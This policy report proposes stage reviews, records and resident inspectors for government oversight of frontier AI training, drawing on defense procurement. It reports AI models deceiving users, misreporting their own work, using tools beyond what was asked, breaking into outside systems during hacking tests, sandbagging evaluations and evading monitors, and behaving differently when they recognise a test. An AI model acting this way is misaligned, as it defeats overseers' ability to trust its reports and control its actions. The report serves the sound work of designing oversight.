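Biden's order requiring reports from AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information about the country's industrial base. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office and rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

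The reporting duty gave officials information about planned training runs but no power to approve them, so a company could report a run one day and start it the next. Officials would still have known about large runs months before anyone offered them a model to test, and could have asked to see the model earlier.

De Mooy writes that compute thresholds are a convenient trigger because a company can measure its compute and knows the figure before training starts. But more efficient methods produce the same ability with less compute, and a company can add dangerous abilities in post-training at little extra cost. She therefore recommends using compute to select models for a closer look, then testing those models for dangerous abilities.

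### State laws

Three states have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ figure and counts compute from later fine-tuning toward it. The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts training such a model, but most of the duties come later. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, and must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

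One of SB 53's duties applies earlier. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. In the invented schedule, staff started using the model in April, so a summary at the end of June could cover the model a month before the federal window opened. That summary would give the office the company's own assessment but no access to the model.

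New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

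None of these laws creates a review at a set stage of training. A company might have to report an incident that occurs during a training run, and an annual audit might fall during a run, but state officials get no general right to test a saved checkpoint or delay the next stage. The laws mainly require companies to write down their plans and tell the state when something has gone badly wrong.

### Proposals in Congress

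Congress could require much more. The most specific proposal for mandatory evaluation is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to take part and supply materials on request, which could include the model's code, parameters and training data.

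The bill would forbid a company to release a model unless it met these obligations, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A company that refused to hand over its parameters could not release the model, but one that cooperated fully could apparently release it even if it did badly in testing, unless Congress later added a standard that models had to pass. Officials would have full access to the evidence but limited power to act on it, which resembles the duty to "consider" technology at Milestone B.

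Other proposals are less definite about evaluation or have different aims:

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, would combine disclosure, independent audits and security testing. De Mooy reports that it also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain systems before deployment, with discrimination as its main concern.
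- The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders after a report of a serious incident.

Critics of the Fable 5 order want Congress to both grant and limit the power to block a model. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials write a finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a released model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Those rules would have made the June order easier to contest, but they apply to models already in use, so a model that is dangerous while still inside the company would need a different rule.

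Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Where a right to look can come from

DoD gets most of its access to weapons from contracts. For AI, the government has five main options, and they differ in how early they could take effect:

| Source | Why the company gives access | Reach into training | Power over release |
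|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | It wants the government's money | Work the government funds, plus anything it can negotiate | The government can refuse to buy |
| Voluntary agreement | It consents | As far as the company permits | None in law |
| Statute | The law requires it | Any stage lawmakers choose | Only if the law provides it |
| License | It needs permission to proceed | From the start, if the license covers training | The agency can refuse |
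| Defense Production Act | The president uses powers Congress has already granted | Planned and current runs, as in 2023 | No general licensing power |

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up and easy to adapt, and CAISI's 40 evaluations show that they can produce real access. But they are weakest when the government most needs them, because a company whose latest checkpoint has done alarmingly well on a test of biological weapons knowledge has more reason than usual to delay the next meeting.

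A license would let the government see the most, because the company has to satisfy officials before it can continue, but it would also face the hardest legal challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting the release of an open model, or access to a model over the internet, would be an administrative prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone can publish. US courts view such rules with suspicion under the First Amendment. They also think the amendment probably does not protect a model's parameters themselves, so the outcome is uncertain.

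A statute that only required companies to report training runs and give testers access would avoid much of that problem, since it would not stop anyone from publishing. It would still have to protect trade secrets. Such a statute seems the most promising source of authority for reviews during training, because Congress could give officials a right to inspect models without first deciding whether they should also be able to withhold approval.

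The Defense Production Act is available sooner but is a weaker basis for a reporting requirement. A new president can revoke a requirement that rests on an executive order, as Trump did, and Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically. The act also lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', which may worry companies more than having to report.

### What DoD learns by buying a model

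DoD is already a large customer for frontier AI. In mid-2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop national security uses for their models. These contracts might seem to let the government examine a model as closely as it examines a missile.

The government mostly cannot see how a frontier model was trained. Suppose DoD buys access to a finished model to help plan the movement of spare parts. Its engineers can give the model 5,000 past planning problems, count the errors and try to trick it into revealing secrets. They will learn a lot about how it behaves in that job. But the company paid for the training and finished it before DoD became involved, and a commercial license normally gives DoD no right to the training records.

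DoD can see more if it pays for new work. If it hires the company to train a version of its model on military logistics data, it can order the records of that training, the test results and perhaps the saved checkpoints. These would cover the last few weeks of the model's development but not the months of pretraining. DoD could negotiate for the earlier records too, but a company with many other customers might give up the contract rather than share them.

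A recent presidential memorandum gives DoD a reason to ask companies how they trained their models. The Congressional Research Service reports that the memorandum requires AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An official could reasonably say that nobody can judge whether a model is controllable without knowing how the company trained it. But a contract requiring this disclosure would cover only models that DoD wants to buy, so a company could keep its most worrying model out of the competition.

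### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that both buys and oversees models might use one role to gain an advantage in the other. A 2026 dispute between DoD and Anthropic tested that concern. The dispute was over how DoD could use Anthropic's models, which were already on its classified networks, not over access to training.

DoD wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement, and that law and policy already governed both. In their view, a supplier should not be able to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that the company will not withdraw it during a crisis.

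Anthropic said it supported most military uses but would not give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance with AI threatened civil liberties. He also said DoD had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because DoD would be treating the company as a danger and its model as essential.

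DoD applied the label to Anthropic in March. According to the Atlantic Council, the label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court over it, and the case was still under way in the summer. OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

DoD was entitled to stop buying from a company whose terms it disliked, but the label also threatened Anthropic's business with other defense contractors. Although DoD's concern about depending on a supplier with its own restrictions is serious, it was willing to keep using the same models if Anthropic changed the contract. The label therefore looks more like a bargaining tool than a finding about security, and it is good evidence that a purchasing dispute can lead the government to use security powers.

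The evidence that the contract dispute caused the Fable 5 order three months later is weaker. A different department issued the order after a specific report about the model's safeguards, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have done the same. The Commerce Department also kept its testing agreement with Anthropic throughout. The timing gives other companies a reason to be nervous, but it does not prove a connection.

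The NSA, which decides which models count as covered, is part of DoD, so a company in a contract dispute with DoD would have to show its unreleased model to an agency of the same department. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation wants DoD to bring in federally funded research centers as independent assessors. The centers' staff could catch technical errors, and the centers take no money from the developers, but they depend on DoD contracts.

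It would be better for an agency that does not buy the models to conduct the reviews. The Atlantic Council proposes giving them to CAISI and letting the export-control bureau restrict a model only on a written CAISI finding. It acknowledges that under its proposal companies may stop sharing information if anything they disclose can lead to a ban, so it argues that the threshold for a review should not depend on what a company volunteers. A compute threshold would meet that condition if companies were legally required to report their training runs, as they briefly were after 2023.

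## Stage reviews for a frontier training run

If Congress gave an agency the right to inspect frontier models during development, the agency would still have to decide when to inspect them. DoD holds its main reviews just before a program commits money or hardware that it cannot easily get back. Frontier model development has four comparable points: before pretraining, before large-scale reinforcement learning, before the company's own staff start using the model, and before release. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks, often by running code or using other software, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

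### Four points for a review

| Stage review | Closest DoD equivalent | Evidence available | Decision it could inform | Too late to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan, before pretraining | PDR | Planned compute and data, results from smaller models, security of the computer cluster, planned tests | Whether to start, which data to leave out, how well to guard the parameters | The chips and buildings, which the company has already paid for |
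| Before large-scale RL | CDR, in part | Tests of the pretrained model, planned tasks and scoring, isolation and monitoring | Whether the model may start acting through tools, and in what environment | The pretraining data and the model's size |
| Before internal use | Milestone decision | Tests of the nearly finished model's abilities and behavior, incidents during RL | Which staff may use it, and with what access | Most of the training cost |
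| Before release | Final acceptance | Tests of the final model with its safeguards, experience from internal use | Release, limit, delay or shelve the model | Anything the model did inside the company |

The comparison with a PDR works well because reviewers can examine a training plan, much like a preliminary design, before anyone has spent the main budget. They can ask whether the data includes papers on growing dangerous viruses, or how easily a thief could copy the parameters. They should also agree now on thresholds for the later reviews, because nobody has a disappointing result to defend yet.

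The review before internal use resembles a milestone decision because it opens a phase with larger consequences. Once staff connect the model to the company's code, a flaw can damage real systems, and the model may start helping to build its successor. Unlike Milestone B, which releases funds for development, this review comes after the company has spent most of the model's budget. Refusing permission therefore saves little money, but it keeps the model away from real systems.

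At final acceptance, the government checks a missile against its contract. A government that is not buying an AI model has no such contract, so it needs a published standard before it can say that the model has failed.

### Is there a critical design review?

Nothing in AI development closely matches a critical design review, where engineers study drawings of something the contractor has not built and predict whether it will work. After pretraining, a developer has a working model instead of drawings, and testers can question it directly.

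The review before RL serves part of the same purpose by giving reviewers a last look before an expensive step. It also resembles a test readiness review, because RL and the accompanying tests can be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm came from an internal evaluation, which a review of what customers receive might not have covered.

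OpenAI has since come close to creating this review for itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI wants this documentation to become a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are under control. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI regards matching their rigor as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to anticipate.

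*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team argues that its alignment training, isolation of the model and live monitoring are adequate. (Alignment means that a model does what its developers and users intend.) Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run.

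Giving each reviewer a veto is stricter than DoD's arrangement, in which one official can approve a program against everyone else's advice. If three reviewers each had a 50 percent chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes were independent, the flaw would get past all three only one time in eight. But OpenAI's reviewers work for the same company, read the same documents and face the same delays, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. OpenAI was still putting the procedure into practice when it published the guidelines.

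### What a pause would cost

Developers' main practical worry about reviews during training is that expensive chips will stand idle. Suppose a company plans a pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, which together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. At $2 per chip-hour, the figures are:

- The run takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.
- The chips cost 100,000 × 3,472 hours × $2 = $694 million.
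- A ten-day pause costs 100,000 × 240 hours × $2 = $48 million.
- Ten days of training add 4 × 10¹⁹ × 864,000 seconds = 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A ten-day pause therefore adds about 7 percent to the cost of the run. The company can avoid it by giving testers a saved checkpoint and continuing to train, but the model will have moved on by the time the results arrive. The gap matters most early in the run, as the following table shows for checkpoints saved at 10²⁶ FLOP and at each doubling:

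| Compute at saved checkpoint | Day saved | Compute after ten days of testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 29 | 1.35 × 10²⁶ | 35% |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 58 | 2.35 × 10²⁶ | 17% |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 116 | 4.35 × 10²⁶ | 9% |

Continuing to train during the tests also has a lower expected cost than pausing. Pausing for ten days would certainly cost $48 million. A company that continues loses that amount only if the tests find a problem serious enough to send it back to the saved checkpoint. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the expected loss is $4.8 million. A thousand chips for the testers would add only $480,000 over the ten days.

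A pause makes sense only when further training is itself dangerous. During pretraining, the model predicts text and has no tools, so the main danger is theft of the parameters, and it is usually enough to test a saved checkpoint while training continues. During RL, the model may be running code on a network and could do harm before testing is finished.

These figures leave out any other work the chips could do during a pause, which would bring the loss below $48 million. They also leave out customers lost to a rival that releases first, which may make the loss much larger.

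### Reviews that already exist

The invented run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day. EU law presumes that a model trained with that much compute poses systemic risk. For such models, the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to "lighter-touch" evaluations at set trigger points. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model or what it can reach. These evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's full testing standards. If one gives a worrying result, the company may have to look more broadly or carry out a full risk assessment. It must complete a full assessment in any case before it puts the model on the market.

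Under the EU's Code of Practice, each company chooses what triggers an evaluation during training, so one might evaluate a run six times and another only twice. But each company has to justify its choice in a written framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. That is more than any US agency receives about a company's plans for testing during training. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the Code is voluntary because a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

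Developers have also used compute as a trigger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists their older rules. OpenAI evaluated at each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at each sixfold increase. Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for better training methods. If we count from 10²⁶ FLOP in the invented run and assume no improvement in methods, OpenAI's rule would require evaluations at 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶, Anthropic's would require one at 4 × 10²⁶, and Google DeepMind's would require none before the run ended at 5 × 10²⁶.

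Those figures are now out of date because companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic's policy, first released in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), went through three new versions between late April and early July 2026 and is now on version 3.4. Google DeepMind announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it would review safety cases before some large internal deployments as well as before releases. An AI company can rewrite its own trigger, whereas a DoD program manager who wants a weaker entry criterion has to ask someone outside the program office.

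OpenAI also uses triggers based on what a model can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release the model. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, and top management can accept or reject the advice. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the EU's AI Act, does depend on legal compute thresholds.

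OpenAI first put the Critical rule into practice in August 2026. Over a few days, tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed large gains in hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out the Critical level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would have government agencies test the model.

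The Hugging Face break-in had already led to other restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and that it was still holding back its largest planned RL run on August 18. The company restarted a large run on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale on September 3. By then the company had also added a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

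OpenAI's experience in August is good evidence that a developer can act on test results in the middle of development, when changes are still fairly easy to make. But some of the pauses came only after an embarrassing incident, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume. The model was on the market 27 days after the first announcement, so any government testing prompted by the announcement had less than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows.

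OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, continues to organize the company's safeguards by stage, treating research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. These stages correspond roughly to the last three reviews in the mapping.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, went on sale. The new version was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them.

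The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. According to *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's account, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had and had not done. It also sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when doing so was unsafe.

OpenAI rejected a nearly finished product shortly before its developer conference, where it usually announces new ones. The Navy did the opposite with the A-12, accepting a design review that the contractors had not completed. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer's own review can stop a product late in development. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it gave up less by shelving the successor than it would have by shelving its only flagship. OpenAI also set the standard itself, and future management could lower it.

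The refusal came at the last of the four points, after OpenAI had paid for the training. Tests of saved checkpoints during RL might have shown when the model began to misreport its work, and the company could have changed the scoring then. It did release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date" at the start of September. The next version, numbered only 0.1 higher, was worse in important ways. If an agency gave every minor version a lighter review, that review would therefore need to test the model's behavior as well as its abilities.

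### Notice of changes and reopened approval

Any approval rests on evidence that can go out of date. Suppose a company tells the agency before pretraining that it will leave detailed virology papers out of the training data. In the third month it adds them because the model is doing badly on biology questions, so the approved training plan no longer describes the run.

After Milestone B, DoD leaves the program manager to judge which changes are significant enough to report. An AI rule could instead place the duty on the company and list the events that require notice:

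- The planned training compute rises by more than 25 percent.
- The company adds a type of data that it had agreed to leave out.
- A saved checkpoint passes a test threshold from the training plan.
- The model gets a new kind of access, such as an open internet connection.
- An incident shows that a safeguard does not work as the company had claimed.

A short deadline would be enough during pretraining, since the hypothetical run would add about 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2 percent of its total, in 72 hours. But an incident during RL may need a phone call the same day.

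The agency would also need the power to reopen an approval, and it should say beforehand what has to stop when it does. DoD rescinded Sentinel's Milestone B, but the contractor kept working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier that year the company let some staff use a model trained for very long tasks, then withdrew access because the model failed in new ways that its tests had missed. The company built new tests from the failures, started monitoring whole sequences of actions and restored limited access. OpenAI's September guidelines apply the same idea to training. They reportedly require the company to start a plan to pause all affected runs if a newly discovered problem might undermine a safety case.

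### Abilities that nobody specified

A skeptic who works on weapons programs might object that a design review compares a design with a specification, and a frontier model has no specification. Nobody writes a requirement that a model be able to break out of a web browser's protections. Testers discover afterwards that it can, as OpenAI's testers did with Astra.

An agency can get around much of this by specifying an upper limit on the model's abilities. Missile reviewers look for signs that a missile will fall short of its required range. Reviewers of a model can instead look for signs that its abilities have passed the level for which the company's current security and monitoring are adequate, without needing to know everything the model will be able to do. They could still miss abilities that nobody thought to test for, a weakness that design reviews share.

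The agency would like to know roughly what a run will produce before it ends, so that it can choose when to test. One thing researchers can predict well is a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text and falls smoothly as compute grows. Suppose small runs indicate that loss can never fall below 1.6 and that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above 1.6. If the loss is 1.80 at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it should be 1.76 at 5 × 10²⁵ and about 1.73 at the end of the invented run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar prediction, in which the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

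A model's abilities are hard to predict from its loss. Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.73 whether the model will write a working attack program. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities have surprised even the developers, and argues that testing and reporting should therefore happen much earlier than with other technologies. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems from much smaller models, but found other abilities hard to forecast.

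Additional training can give some advance warning of new abilities. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues trained weaker models further on a particular task, which made the ability to do that task appear earlier. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have it. If that held for the invented run, testers could learn something about the final model from a checkpoint saved on day 36, when the run had used a quarter of its compute. The method covers only tasks the testers have chosen, and a result on standard benchmarks may not carry over to hacking or biology.

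A checkpoint from the middle of a run can also look weaker than it is. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters toward the end of pretraining, which noticeably improves the model. Testers should ask for a copy that has been through a short version of that final phase and some post-training. Otherwise they may mistake an unfinished model's clumsiness for a lack of ability.

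OpenAI has proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model reaches a new threshold on a shared measure, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity would be one of the measures. It is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.73 gives a perplexity of about 5.6, as if the model were choosing among 5.6 equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is easy to measure during a run, and a company would find it hard to dispute. But companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would need a common set of texts and a common unit to compare scores. OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what a company would have to do to pass.

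The threshold for telling the agency should be lower than the threshold for stopping, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, because tests and decisions take time. If a model gains 5 points on a 100-point hacking test every ten days, and officials need 20 days to test it and decide, the two thresholds have to be at least 10 points apart. The gap should probably be wider, since Astra's improvement became clear within a few days.

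### Models that recognize tests

Thresholds are unreliable if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. 卜 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for tracking whether a model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them.

Good behavior is much weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, even though the suspicion does not necessarily change its behavior. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. If it suspected nothing, they could be fairly confident that it misbehaves in less than 0.3 percent of such cases. If it suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 provide clean evidence, and testers could be equally confident only that the rate is below about 7 percent.

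The same doubt applies to one of OpenAI's best results for GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. That could mean that Astra is much better behaved or that it is better at spotting a trap.

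This is less of a problem for tests of ability, because the developer can train the model to do its best on a task or reward it for succeeding. But OpenAI found in an experiment that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could deliberately do worse on evaluations without its monitors detecting it. This shows only that a model can hide an ability, not that Astra has done so on its own.

Reviewers can respond by relying less on staged scenarios. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits in which investigators try to expose bad behavior. Real tasks contain fewer clues that someone is watching. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as they flagged Sol. Reviewers can also compare saved checkpoints. They should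 be much more cautious if a model's bad behavior disappears when the model starts to mention tests than if it fades earlier.

The hardest objection is that a model, unlike a missile's motor, may behave better when it is being tested. More frequent reviews do not solve this problem. An agency should therefore treat a bad result in an alignment test as strong evidence and a good one as weak evidence, and should ask for more than passed tests before it lets a model use powerful tools.

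### Many small updates

Post-training can change a model after a review, and developers may release a new version within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, planned GPT-6.1 for October and released GPT-6.2 in November. An agency that applied the full review process to every version would fall behind or delay everyone.

The review before RL helps a little, since it covers the environment and safeguards for a whole run instead of one version of the model. For the other reviews, the agency could borrow the delta review, in which DoD's engineers review only what has changed. Similarly, the EU's Code doesn't require companies to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate".

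Suppose a company releases a version every month, and each needs a ten-day review before internal use and another before release. That makes 12 × 2 × 10 = 240 days of reviews a year. If only two of the versions come from a new pretraining run or a large new RL run, the agency could give those two the full reviews, which take 40 days. It could spend two days on each of the other ten, bringing the yearly total to 60 days. The two-day reviews would be largely automated, and they should include tests for deception because of GPT-6.1 Astra.

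Small changes can still add up. Suppose a model scores 45 on the hacking test and each monthly update adds 2 points. If the agency requires a full review only when an update adds more than 5 points, no update qualifies, and the model passes 60 after eight months without a full review. The agency should instead compare each update with the last version that had a full review. The third update would then be 6 points above that version and would trigger another full review.

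Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods, even if compute had barely grown. Six months would be far too long at 2026's pace of progress, but counting accumulated changes was sensible.

### Fixed reviews or continuous review?

If models change this often, the agency might do better to replace set stages with continuous monitoring. OpenAI already monitors its own training this way. Software inspects the model's internal activity at every token it generates and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent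 to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

Continuous review would catch a model that starts attacking a network two months before its next stage review. It also gives the company no single date to prepare for. But it doesn't force anyone to make a decision, so officials who see a score creep up each week can keep waiting for another week of data. Monitoring is also getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage.

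Fixed reviews force a decision, and both sides know the date and criteria in advance, so a company can plan its tests and budget around them. Fixed reviews also make it easier to treat competitors alike, which matters because a company that holds back alone may fall behind, as OpenAI argues in its proposal for shared thresholds. But fixed reviews can miss what happens between dates, and a company may rush a risky step to finish it before the next review.

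Hastings-Woodhouse would combine regular reports with extra ones when compute grows by a set amount or a model shows a specified ability. Her proposal is for a government-run project, where officials would not have to negotiate for access. The combination also suits private developers, if the agency uses each kind of review for what it does best. The agency would hold fixed reviews before pretraining, large-scale RL, internal use and release, when it can still refuse permission for the next step. Between these reviews, the company would monitor the run against thresholds in the training plan, and crossing one would bring the next review forward.

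The training-plan review could be fairly light, since officials can examine a saved checkpoint a few weeks later. The agency should spend most of its time on the reviews before RL and before internal use, because they happen before the model can act on real systems and before the company has announced a release date that it would have to abandon.

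## Records and resident government staff at an AI developer

In a stage review before large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) or internal use, officials would mostly judge evidence that the AI company produced itself. The Navy has the same problem with its missile, so it relies on the contract data requirements list (CDRL) and on DCMA's staff at the plant. If Congress gave an agency the right to inspect AI developers, the agency could use a version of each.

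### Six records, each tied to a decision

A first list for such an agency might look like this:

| Record | Trigger | Recipient | Form | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | 30 days before pretraining | Review agency | Delivery | Whether pretraining may start, and which test thresholds apply later |
| Compute record | Monthly, and at each doubling of compute after 10²⁶ FLOP | Resident staff | On-site access to logs | When to test a saved checkpoint |
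| Evaluation results | Before RL, internal use and release, or when a score crosses a threshold | Review agency and resident staff | Results delivered, full transcripts on site | Whether the model may enter the next stage |
| Change notice | A listed event, such as new training data or a failed safeguard | Review agency's duty officer | Delivery within 72 hours, or a phone call the same day during RL | Whether to reopen an approval |
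| Security report | Quarterly, and within 24 hours of a suspected theft | Security specialists with clearances | On-site access only | Whether the company's security is good enough for a model this capable |
| Internal-use report | Before staff first use the model, then monthly | Resident staff | Summary delivered, logs on site | Which staff may use the model, and with what access |

A change notice is useful only if someone reads it promptly, even on a weekend. For urgent warnings about AI, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US intelligence system whose messages take priority over all others. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

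The agency should take delivery of whatever it needs to make a decision and defend it later, and leave the rest on the company's systems. The company could then alter a file between visits, but hashes would let the agency detect this with little effort. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a large log from its hash. If the company delivers the hash of each month's computing log, resident staff can recalculate it a year later to find out whether anyone has edited the log since, though not whether the log was accurate in the first place.

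Officials can keep the list short by asking what finding in each record would change their decision. If a training plan included papers on growing dangerous viruses, for example, they might refuse permission for pretraining. The minutes of every safety meeting probably wouldn't affect their decision.

A general demand for "all documents relevant to safety" would let the company decide what is relevant, and could produce more records than the agency can read. Anthropic recently searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for security incidents. An inspector who read one a minute for the 1,476 hours that DCMA expects of an employee each year would need more than 5,400 years to read them all. The Navy ordered plenty of data on the A-12 and still learned too late that the aircraft was in trouble.

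A specific request can also make a company search its own records more thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, it noticed a set that the scan had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

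The agency should order evidence as well as conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. If she is right, a record that states only that a model "passed" an alignment test is almost useless. The description of the evaluation record should require the number of attempts, the tools the model had, the failures and the full transcripts.

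In case the list misses something important, the agency could also require an index of the company's internal technical reports, like the data accession list in a weapon contract, and let resident staff open any report in the index.

### What resident staff would inspect

Suppose three government specialists work at an AI company and plan their year with DCMA's risk scores:

| Process | Likelihood | Consequence | Score | Reason for the likelihood rating |
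|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of internal use | 3 | 5 | 22, high | The process is new and nobody has checked it |
| Evaluation | 4 | 4 | 21, high | The company has twice set up a test environment wrongly |
| Control of the parameters | 2 | 5 | 19, moderate | The company recently withstood a simulated attack by government hackers |

To check internal use of a model, inspectors would compare the date of each approval with the date staff first used the model. They would also check whether the model had any access that the approval did not mention, and whether anyone had closed a monitoring alert without investigating it. They could start with the company's own written description of the process, if it has one, and look for places where practice differs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, covers review before internal deployment, monitoring of internal use and the security of model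 parameters.

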